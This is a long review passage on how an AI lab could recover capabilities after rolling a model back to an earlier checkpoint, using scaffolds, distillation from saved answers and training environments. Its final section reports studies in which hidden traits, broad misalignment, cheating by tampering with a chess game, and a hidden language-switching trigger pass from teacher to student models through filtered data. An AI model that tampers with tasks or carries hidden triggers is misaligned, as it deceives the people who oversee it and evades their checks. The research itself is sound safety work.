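Better tools can greatly improve an agent. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple coding agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, their system picked an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent read the logs of its own test runs, proposed an improvement and wrote it into its own code. The new version joined the archive if it could still edit code. After about two weeks, the best agent solved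 50.0 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems, up from 20.0 percent at the start, with no change to the model's weights. The agent could now view selected lines of a file, replace a single passage, make several attempts at a task and ask a model to choose the best one.

Stored memory is less dependable after a rollback. Entries that describe the work, such as a note about which dataset spoiled a test, stay true, but others correct the later model's habits. The system in *Sage-Evolve-Preview*, for example, looks for mistakes its agent keeps making, such as skipping a check, and changes the prompts or memory rules to prevent them. An earlier model may make different mistakes, which these changes won't prevent.

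Notes may also be hard for another model to read. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played puzzle games that come without instructions, keeping notes in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a series of moves. ARC Prize found these notes more precise and compact than other models' notes, but did not test whether another model could follow them. In a different setup, where Astra could run code, it wrote programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat, predict the patrols and check its predictions against the game. Such programs are easier for another model to use than notes, because it can run them without understanding them.

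Tests are especially valuable to a weaker model because they let it recognize its rare successes. In *Sage-Evolve-Preview*, a change to the scaffold has to fix a recorded failure without spoiling decisions that previously went well. A lab that keeps these recorded cases could let an earlier model keep changing the scaffold with less risk of damage. But tests can be wrong. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues checked their scoring program on 50 solutions known to be correct, it rejected 23.

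A lab can also spend more computing power on each answer, for example by running several agents and keeping the best result. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that this can't do better than the best single agent eventually could, though it gets there sooner. A majority vote can do better, but only if the agents fail on different tasks. In their test of 30 agents from one model family on 55 software problems, more than half the agents failed on 23 problems.

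### Gains without retraining

Researchers have known for years that such additions can substitute for a larger training run. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques such as tool use, prompting and scaffolding, and expressed each gain as the increase in training compute needed to match it. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than twentyfold. These figures come from models that are now old, and each applies only to particular tests.

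The ARC-AGI-3 results show how much the harness can affect a recent model's score. The benchmark consists of two-dimensional games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal, and a model's score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize reported that the model had scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

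| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

In the Standard harness, raising effort from low to maximum added 45 points. With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting hardly mattered. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

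OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on these games. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew past 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut the amount of text it wrote to about a sixth.

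If OpenAI went back from Astra to Sol and kept the better harness, Sol would score about three times as high as it does in the official harness. It would still be well behind Astra, even if Astra used the Standard harness. This comparison is rough because Astra's scores come from a semi-private set of games. Sol's official score is only 7.8 percent, so its results on the public games probably overstate its ability. News reports often compare that 7.8 percent with Astra's 99.9 percent, but TNW notes that the two scores come from different harnesses.

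OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in context, which may explain why the settings help so much. A checkpoint from before such training might benefit less from them.

### Scaffolds built with another model

OpenAI was already using both settings in its products when it tested Sol, so Sol's improvement doesn't show that a scaffold built with a later model helps an earlier one. Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing this by running the best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which had evolved on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on two other models.

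| Model | Original scaffold (%) | Evolved scaffold (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 | 40.5 |

Both of the other models are newer than the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the system used, so this experiment tested transfer to later models, not earlier ones. The benefit of the evolved scaffold depended heavily on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in the original scaffold, but scored 9.5 points higher in the evolved one. If good scaffolds generally help stronger models more, a lab that reverts the weights also loses some of the benefit of its scaffold.

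*Sage-Evolve-Preview* offers a closer parallel to a rollback, and its task was itself AI research. The researchers developed their scaffold on their own post-training runs, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent. They then froze the scaffold and used it on PostTrainBench, where an agent has to improve other models at seven kinds of task. With Opus 4.8 as the agent, the average score of the improved models rose from 35.7 with the standard scaffold to 42.3 with the new one. With GLM-5.2, a weaker agent from another company, it rose from 30.3 to 37.2, slightly above the score for Opus 4.8 with the standard scaffold. A lab that replaced Opus 4.8 with GLM-5.2 would lose 5.1 points if it kept the new scaffold and 12.0 if it also went back to the standard one.

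About half of the average gain came from one test of calling software functions, so the scaffold made much less difference elsewhere. GLM-5.2 is also not an earlier version of Opus 4.8. Still, the result suggests that a scaffold developed with a stronger research agent can be just as useful to a weaker one. The new scaffold made most recurring mistakes much rarer with both agents. Runaway text generation fell only slightly, probably because it comes from the model itself.

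Written instructions can help a far weaker model. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents*, Xue and Yang (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise a skill document for Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, based on the small model's attempts at tasks. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 30.6 to 65.3 percent without any change to its weights. On questions about spreadsheets, its score rose only from 21.1 to 24.6 percent. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the mathematics document without using any attempts, the score fell to 27.4 percent, so most of the benefit came from tailoring the document to this particular model's attempts. A skill document that a lab has tuned to its later model may therefore suit the earlier one less well.

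Xue and Yang also varied which model was in charge of improving the document. They used two procedures. SkillOpt prescribed every stage, from collecting attempts to accepting an edit, while the other let the model in charge decide what to examine, what to change and when to stop. The table gives Qwen3.5-4B's scores with the finished documents. It had scored 30.6 percent in mathematics and 66.9 percent on search questions with the starting documents.

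| Model in charge | Mathematics, own process (%) | Mathematics, fixed process (%) | Search questions, own process (%) | Search questions, fixed process (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.3 | 61.3 | 75.1 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 49.2 | 58.9 | 68.1 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | No valid action | 55.6 | No valid action | 65.8 |

GPT-5.5 did better when it designed its own process than when it followed a fixed one, while the medium-sized Qwen3.5-27B did better with the fixed process. When Qwen3.5-27B designed its own, its results didn't fall below the starting point, but it missed much of the possible gain. The smallest model couldn't use the open-ended interface at all. Each score comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

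A newer scaffold isn't always better for an older model. As models improve, labs have reason to drop fixed procedures and let the model make more decisions. After a rollback, the earlier model may need those procedures again, so W₀ may work best with a mixture of C₁'s tools and C₀'s step-by-step instructions.

### The ceiling that frozen weights impose

An earlier model can also go on improving the scaffold it inherits. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ask how far a model can get in this way if its weights stay frozen. Let V(z) be the quality of a piece of work z, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let η_t be the average improvement in round t of revision. Since quality can't exceed 1, all the improvements together can't exceed the room left at the start:

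η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V(z₀).

They then assume that a model with weights W can't get past some limit V*(W), whatever scaffold it builds. The total improvement is at most V*(W) − V(z₀). An agent that starts at 0.4 and has a limit of 0.7 can gain no more than 0.3, so its improvements must eventually shrink toward zero.

The inequality limits the agent's total gain but not when that gain occurs. The agent might gain almost nothing for fifty rounds, then gain 0.2 in one round after writing a tool that lets it check changes it couldn't check before. Frozen weights therefore guarantee an eventual ceiling, but the agent's behavior can still change suddenly below it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that auditors should watch for changes to the scaffold as well as the weights, because AI companies' safety frameworks mostly call for new tests after training. Restoring an old checkpoint involves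 no training, so a lab might rely on the tests it ran when that checkpoint was new. Those tests covered (W₀, C₀), so the lab would need new ones for (W₀, C₁).

The mathematics is simple, and the researchers checked most of it with proof-checking software. The argument depends on two assumptions they did not test: that rewriting the scaffold can widen the range of changes an agent can make, and that the ceiling V*(W) exists. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20 to 50 percent fits the first assumption but doesn't prove it. The evolved agent makes several attempts at each task, so it may only be more reliable at tasks the original agent could already solve occasionally.

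Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that could distinguish between these, but they haven't run it. They would keep the model fixed and give it four scaffolds in turn: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that lets the agent write and keep new tools. For each, they would measure the gain per round and the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If that share stayed the same across all four scaffolds, their hypothesis would be wrong.

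Their existing data can't settle the matter. When two Claude models revised their own solutions to software problems, the average gain per round shrank from 0.156 to 0.029 for the stronger model and from 0.097 to 0.033 for the weaker one. But the program stopped working on a problem once the solution passed and counted every later round as zero gain, which would produce a decline even without a ceiling. In 401 real programming sessions with AI help, the amount of code changed also fell from one saved version to the next, but it did the same in 9,395 sessions from before programmers had AI tools.

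Even if both assumptions hold, the ceiling may not apply after a rollback. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues define V*(W) as the limit for any scaffold that the model itself can construct. An earlier model that inherits C₁ has a scaffold it may never have been able to build, so it may exceed its own V*(W₀). The limit also assumes frozen weights, but a lab's scaffold for AI research includes the code for training new models. Once the earlier model uses that code to train a successor, V*(W₀) no longer limits what the lab can achieve.

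### Extending the later model's code

A research codebase needs constant changes. At a lab like Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the new code, a rollback would leave an earlier model to extend software written largely by its successors. Even if that code has no hidden flaws and the staff understand it, the earlier model may not understand it well enough to change it safely.

None of these experiments had an earlier model extend a later one's code. The nearest evidence comes from Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, who took 55 real problems from public software projects written by people and gave them to Claude Sonnet and the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet's solutions passed every test on 71 to 75 percent of the problems, and Haiku's on 29 to 38 percent, depending on the instructions. At most 2.9 percent of revision rounds lowered the score, and more than half of Haiku's left it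 unchanged. An earlier model might therefore leave many faults in place but break little that the tests can detect.

The researchers found no comparable gap in everyday development work when they compared 335 sessions in which programmers at a software company had used either Claude Opus or the less capable Sonnet. With both models, the net number of lines added was about 55 percent of all lines added or deleted. However, the programmers chose the model themselves, and often used Opus to plan and Sonnet to carry out the plan. The measure also doesn't show whether the code works.

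Maintenance may be harder when the later model has built tools that nobody planned. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, Live-SWE-Agent was the first software agent to keep rewriting its own scaffold, especially its tools, while it was running. Tools produced this way may have no documentation beyond what the agent wrote. If the earlier model can't maintain one of them, the lab can return to an older version if it has kept one, but it loses the improvements made since. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, keeps every working agent. Alternatively, the lab could make the earlier model a better programmer by training it on its successor's code and on records of how the successor wrote it.

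## Synthetic data and distillation into a reverted model

A lab that trains an earlier model on records of its successor's work is using distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. Labs usually do this to give a smaller, cheaper model the skills of a larger one. After a rollback, the lab can use the deleted model as the teacher for its predecessor, as long as it still has the deleted model's answers. These answers are a kind of synthetic data, which is training data that a model wrote or graded.

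### From saved answers to a trained student

While the teacher is still running, the lab has it answer a large set of prompts several times each. The lab then filters out wrong answers, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with a known one or by running code against tests. Finally, it fine-tunes the student to predict the remaining answers token by token. A lab that has rolled back may already have generated and filtered the answers, leaving only the fine-tuning to do.

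DeepSeek used this procedure partway through building its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company sampled several answers per prompt from an intermediate checkpoint, kept only the correct ones, and removed any that mixed languages or were hard to read. That left about 600,000 worked solutions, mostly in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek then added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks. The full set is about 4.3 billion tokens, or roughly 17 gigabytes of plain text.

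If x is a prompt and y₁, …, y_T are the tokens of a saved answer, the student learns by reducing the loss

L(θ) = −Σ_t log p_θ(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}),

where p_θ is the probability that the student, with weights θ, gives to the next saved token. A token to which the student already gave a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.1 to the loss, while one it thought had a 1 percent chance adds 4.6. Training therefore changes the student most where the teacher wrote something the student wouldn't have. The formula needs the teacher's text and nothing else from the teacher. The text may also pass on unwanted traits that a check for correct answers can't detect.

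### What the lab loses without a running teacher

Some forms of distillation do need the teacher itself. At every position in a text, a model gives a probability to each possible next token, and these probabilities hold much more information than the one token it ends up writing. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each position. The student then reduces

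D = Σ_v p_θ(v) · log [p_θ(v) / p_T(v)],

where v runs over the possible next tokens and p_T is the teacher's probability. A lab could have stored such probabilities alongside the teacher's own answers, but it can't have stored them for answers the student has yet to write.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, compared on-policy distillation from a stronger teacher with reinforcement learning at equal amounts of computation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 textbook, credits a related method with cutting computation by a factor of 10 to 100, but Liu and colleagues found a reduction that large only when the teacher was a later checkpoint of the student. Reinforcement learning needed about 10^19 operations to bring a model with 4 billion weights to 33.9 percent on competition mathematics. Distillation from the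 resulting checkpoint brought the original model to the same score with a sixth of the computation, or a fiftieth when the student made one attempt per problem instead of eight. When the teacher was not trained from the student, distillation generally did worse than reinforcement learning.

A reverted model and its successor are such a pair, so a lab that deletes the successor loses a very efficient distillation method. But a lab that still has the successor's weights can load them instead of distilling them. Distillation is still useful to a lab that deletes the finished model but overlooks the specialists it was made from. Liu and colleagues trained one specialist in mathematics and one in programming, then distilled both into a single student using 5.2 percent of the resources needed to train the specialists.

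Deleting the teacher also means it can no longer help the student correct mistakes during a task. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), the student begins a task and the teacher takes over partway through for a few steps, which become training data. On a test of command-line programming, this method beat the best result from complete teacher demonstrations while spending 83 percent less on the teacher. Complete demonstrations eventually stop helping because they follow from the teacher's decisions and rarely show how to recover from the student's errors. A lab that has only saved transcripts of the teacher's work will have the same problem on long tasks.

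### Why imitation costs less than the original training

Reinforcement learning is expensive largely because the model has to find good answers by trial and error. Suppose a model with N weights solves a certain kind of problem 1 percent of the time, and each answer is 5,000 tokens long. In Liu and colleagues' accounting, writing a token takes 2N operations and learning from it takes 6N. The model needs 100 attempts on average to find one correct answer, which costs

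100 × 5,000 × 2N = 1,000,000N

operations before it has learned anything. Learning from one saved answer costs 5,000 × 6N = 30,000N, or about a thirty-third as much. The advantage shrinks as the model improves and needs fewer attempts. If it never solves the problem, though, the search never ends, whereas a saved answer is still useful.

DeepSeek did something very close to a rollback followed by a recovery. After collecting 800,000 examples, it went back to the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and fine-tuned it on those examples instead of continuing to train the checkpoint that had written the solutions.

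| Test | Later checkpoint that wrote the solutions (%) | Base model after training on the collection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 74.0 | 78.1 |
| MATH-500 (school competition problems) | 95.9 | 95.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63.5 | 64.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 44.6 | 45.6 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 28.2 | 24.9 |

In an earlier experiment, the same base model started reinforcement learning with a score of 15.6 percent on AIME. Fine-tuning on saved text was therefore enough to recover the later checkpoint's skill at mathematics. The programming results are harder to interpret because the collection also included software engineering examples from other sources. If DeepSeek had deleted the later checkpoint just before the fine-tuning, the result would have been the same.

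The reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, R1's experimental forerunner, took 101,000 processor-hours, and creating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000. Guo and colleagues don't give a separate figure for the fine-tuning, but it can be roughly estimated from the size of the data. The model uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained on the data two or three times over. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that such training achieves 15 to 35 percent of a processor's peak speed. The fine-tuning would then have taken between 1,500 and 5,400 processor-hours, or three to eleven hours on the 512 processors DeepSeek used, compared with 198 hours for R1-Zero on the same number of processors.

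Returning to the base model in this way is common. *CUA-Master* (2026) describes a computer-use agent that its developers retrain from the same base checkpoint in every round to avoid drift from repeated training. The training data accumulate from round to round, as in *Sage-Evolve-Preview*, so developers who lose the latest checkpoint need to repeat only one round of fine-tuning.

### How much saved text is enough

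DeepSeek also used the collection to train smaller models from other companies. It fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 on the 800,000 examples, and separately trained the same base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model did better on every test, scoring 57.2 percent on LiveCodeBench compared with 40.2 percent for the reinforcement-learning model.

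Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, showed that a much smaller collection can be effective. They gathered 59,029 questions and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning on each. They then removed badly formatted examples and questions that an ordinary Qwen model could already answer. They chose 1,000 of the remaining examples, covering 50 subjects and favoring long chains of reasoning. Fine-tuning on these took 26 minutes on 16 processors, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) prices at a few tens of dollars.

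| Training of a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model | Saved examples | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond, science questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard release, no reasoning training | 0 | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | 0 | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| DeepSeek's distillation | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

The comparison is inexact because s1 started from the standard release, while DeepSeek's two models started from the base model underlying that release. Still, training on a thousand examples worked about as well as a long course of reinforcement learning. Muennighoff and colleagues raised s1's AIME score to 56.7 percent by adding the word "Wait" to its reasoning whenever it was about to stop early, which made it continue.

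The grading model marked only 53.6 percent of the thousand solutions correct. The student apparently learned a way of working more than particular facts, and it probably already had most of the necessary mathematics. Choosing the examples well mattered more than having many of them. Training on all 59,000 gave no substantial improvement, while picking 1,000 at random, or by length or variety alone, lowered the AIME score by around 30 points on average. A lab that deletes most of the saved answers to make a rollback last may therefore achieve very little.

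*Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, November 2026) is a small study of a skill that automated AI research needs, diagnosing why a training run failed. It used 1,877 artificial tasks. Fine-tuning on 1,200 model solutions raised the score on the hard tasks from 0.311 to 0.785, while 15 steps of reinforcement learning raised it only to 0.314. The comparison favors imitation because 15 steps is a very short run. But the whole study cost only $8.69 in computing, and reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning added only modest gains on unfamiliar kinds of task.

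### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Commercial developers appear to want far more than a thousand examples. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's outputs.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming by agents, tool use |
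| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, programming, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic also reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If this is right, MiniMax thought it was worth changing its plans immediately to use a better teacher model.

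All of this comes from Anthropic, which cites network addresses, account data and confirmation from industry partners. Outsiders can't check those records. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips. Fortune (2026) reports the campaigns as an allegation. Even if the count is accurate, there may be far fewer training examples than exchanges, because an agent may need dozens of exchanges to finish one task and a filter may discard many of the results. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are 16 times DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, but they may have yielded much less usable material than that ratio suggests.

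Denain and Wu looked for signs of such borrowing in the companies' spending. A company that learns from a stronger model should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should take up a larger share of its research computing. The share was 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 9.6 percent for OpenAI. But the difference depends largely on an uncertain estimate for MiniMax's Hailuo models, and without them MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

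A lab that rolls back its own model has an easier task than these companies, because it may already hold millions of the model's answers in its logs. But it can't stop competitors from training on the answers they have collected, even long after it has withdrawn the model and erased its own copies.

### Where distillation falls short

A student model can't always learn what its teacher can do. Liu and colleagues trained their model with 4 billion weights using three teachers that had been trained by reinforcement learning. The student scored 35.8 percent with a teacher of its own size, 34.5 with one twice as large and 33.0 with one more than three times as large, although the larger teachers were better at mathematics. Distillation tended to work better when student and teacher already agreed on the likeliest next tokens. The teachers were running during these tests, but training on saved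 text has a similar limit. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) cites evidence that models with 3 billion weights or fewer don't consistently benefit from long chains of reasoning and learn better from short ones.

The student's base model also matters. After training on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 70.0 percent on AIME, slightly below the Qwen model with 32 billion. If a lab reverts only to the start of post-training, it avoids both problems because the student has the same size and base model as the deleted teacher. A lab that returns to the previous generation will probably recover less.

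Saved answers also cover only the kinds of task that somebody gave the teacher. Most of DeepSeek's examples are a single question and answer, and Guo and colleagues warn that this may limit R1 in longer conversations. The filter narrows the coverage further, because a program can check a bug fix but not a research plan. A lab would therefore have far fewer verified examples of its deleted model's research judgment than of its programming.

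A model trained on a small collection of saved answers can also learn too narrowly. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) describes training a small Qwen model with a stronger teacher model's solutions to 128 hard problems. Fine-tuning on the solutions raised the model's average score by only 3.0 points, apparently because it memorized one path through each problem. Two other methods showed the model part of a solution, rewarded it for finishing the problem correctly, and gradually removed the help. They raised the score by 9.0 and 10.5 points using the same 128 solutions. These methods need a program that can check whether the model has finished correctly, so saved answers are more useful to a lab that has also kept its graders.

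### Training environments and graders

A reinforcement learning environment consists of tasks, a place to carry them out, such as a simulated computer, and a grader that scores the result. It does not need to include worked solutions, and R1-Zero's AIME score rose to 77.9 percent without them. A lab that deleted every saved answer but kept its environments could therefore train the capability again, though it would have to repeat the search for solutions.

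Building good graders takes considerable work, but none of it depends on the weights of the model in training. DeepSeek collected 7,655 competitive programming problems whose official tests weren't public and had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generated test cases. It then used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and selected tests that incorrect submissions failed. For some other questions, DeepSeek-V3 compared each answer with a reference answer. Both models were weaker at reasoning than R1, so a lab that has reverted to an earlier model can still run graders of this kind and make new ones.

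The same environments can be used to train successive models. *CUA-Master* creates a checking program along with each synthetic task and uses these programs to supply rewards for reinforcement learning without further human grading. Outside developers also seem to value such material. Anthropic says that companies distilling its models also use them to generate tens of thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria.

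An environment helps a model only if its tasks roughly match the model's ability. Cai and colleagues' formula shows that ordinary reinforcement learning teaches nothing when every attempt fails. A model also has nothing left to learn from tasks when every attempt succeeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, compares several public collections of programming tasks for a model with 14 billion weights. Reinforcement learning reliably helped on only one, a set of 4,578 tasks. The easy collections produced tiny gains, and the guide recommends distillation for the hardest.

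A lab's newest environments may therefore be too hard for the model it has restored, because it built them to challenge that model's successor. The lab can fine-tune the restored model on saved answers until it occasionally succeeds, then continue with reinforcement learning. Without saved answers, the lab would first have to train the model on older, easier environments, if it still had them.

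## Unwanted traits that can return through saved data and code

A lab that reverts a model because it deceives users or cheats at its tasks will want to recover the lost capabilities without the fault. It can do this quickly by training the restored model on the withdrawn model's saved answers, after checking that they are correct. Experiments since 2025 suggest that such answers can also bring back the fault, even when nobody can find anything wrong with them.

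### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can acquire another model's traits from data unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment. They told a teacher model in its system prompt that it loved a certain animal and thought about it all the time, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except properly formatted numbers and kept 10,000 of the rest. They then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the original model, on those numbers without the instruction about the animal. For comparison, they fine-tuned a control student on numbers from a model that had no such instruction.

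When asked for a favorite animal, student models often named their teacher's. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in Qwen2.5-7B, which originally named the wolf in 8.9 percent of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, it did so in up to 50.4 percent when it had its usual system prompt. Preferences for politicians can pass on even more strongly. In experiments by van der Weijden and colleagues, the student of a teacher that preferred Donald Trump named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with about 0.06 percent for the control student.

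Inspecting the data would not have exposed the difference. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a teacher's numbers from the control numbers, and it scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5.

### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain the effect. Let θ₀ be the weights from which teacher and student both start, and let θ₀ + δ be the teacher's weights after it has acquired the trait. The matrix J describes how the model's outputs on a given prompt respond to small changes in the weights, so the teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by about Jδ. If the student takes one small training step of size η to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's, its weights move by

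Δ = η·Jᵀ·J·δ.

To see whether this step points in the teacher's direction, multiply it by δ:

δ·Δ = η·|Jδ|² ≥ 0.

The result is never negative, and it is zero only if the teacher answers the prompt exactly as the original model would. This holds whatever the prompt is about, so even learning to write numbers like the teacher moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, which differ from the original model's partly because of the trait. If the student starts from other weights, it has a different J, and the step may go in any direction.

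The theorem covers only one small training step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee the same effect over the many steps of real training. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) also treats the theorem as a local result that may fail once the teacher has moved far from the starting point.

Early experiments fitted the theory well. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer of a preference for owls from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, had it answer unrelated questions, and removed anything to do with letters or spelling. A student with the same base model, trained on the remaining answers, improved from 27.3 to 59.8 percent at counting letters. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5 percent, about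 the same as its control, although it could learn to count letters when trained on the task directly. Saved answers on other subjects might therefore restore some of a lost capability as well as a fault.

Shared starting weights help a great deal in passing a trait from teacher to student, but they are not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of student models on number sequences and counted those that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did. The table shows the results for small Pythia models.

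| What teacher and student share | Students above every control (%) | Median increase among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47 | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data only | 16 | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19 | 0.8 |

A rollback often produces the pairing in the first row. If the lab returns to the checkpoint from just before post-training, its successor was trained directly from the restored model, and δ is everything that post-training added, including the fault. Going further back should weaken the effect. Tang and colleagues also paired checkpoints from different points in one pretraining run, and found that earlier students generally acquired less of a late teacher's preference. Returning to a previous generation with different starting weights should weaken the effect more. But distillation tends to work best between closely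 related models, so the student most exposed to the teacher's faults is also the one that learns most from its answers.

### From a narrow fault to a general one

A favorite animal is a harmless trait, so researchers have also tried the method with teachers that behave badly. They often produce these teachers by training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples. Betley and colleagues started this line of work with *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which they fine-tuned models on programs with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic answers to general questions (findings summarized in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as teaching material. Saved data with a narrow defect may therefore cause much broader misbehavior in a model trained on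 it.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) combined the two lines of research in an experiment that closely resembles a rollback. The researchers misaligned copies of Llama-3.1-8B by training each on one narrow kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice. These teacher models then answered a broad set of ordinary questions. Another company's model removed harmful or incoherent answers, and the researchers trained the original Llama on the rest.

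Before this training, Llama gave coherent but harmful answers to 6.7 percent of the test questions. The teachers did so 83.3 percent of the time on average, and the students 57.6 percent. The filter may have missed some subtly bad advice in the students' training data. That explanation is less plausible for a second set of students, which learned from the teachers' solutions to mathematics problems and still gave harmful answers 25.6 percent of the time. A lab is most likely to keep data of this kind, because it can check the solutions automatically.

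Dubiński and colleagues tested cheating, a fault closer to those that worry AI labs. They altered a teacher model to cheat in a chess game it could win only by tampering with the game. Student models trained on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. The training used both the numbers and the teacher's probabilities for each one, so the result applies to a lab that has stored such probabilities with its data.

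Plain text can also pass on a complex trait, but less efficiently. In another of their experiments, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on 90,000 number sequences with stored probabilities did the same 23.5 percent of the time. A student trained on the numbers alone needed 4.5 million sequences, and its rate peaked at 17.0 percent before falling to 8.5 percent. Such a hidden trigger is worrying because the student behaved normally when a prompt contained no woman's name.

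### How much a lab should worry

Subliminal learning does not happen reliably. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost none in Ministral, and some Qwen students became less likely to name the teacher's animal. Nief and colleagues saw none in Llama 3.1. But Askin and colleagues passed misalignment to a Llama 3.1 model using ordinary answers instead of numbers, so a model that doesn't pick up traits from one kind of data may still pick them up from another.

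Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is a byproduct of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training only a small addition to the weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, as a lab rebuilding its main model might do. Tang and colleagues did observe the effect when training all the weights, though in a model with only 160 million of them. The effect also depended on the prompt. When Nief and colleagues removed the system prompt they had used in training, the wolf's share fell from 50.4 to 12.9 percent. This limits the damage, but a lab could also miss a trait by testing with the wrong prompt.

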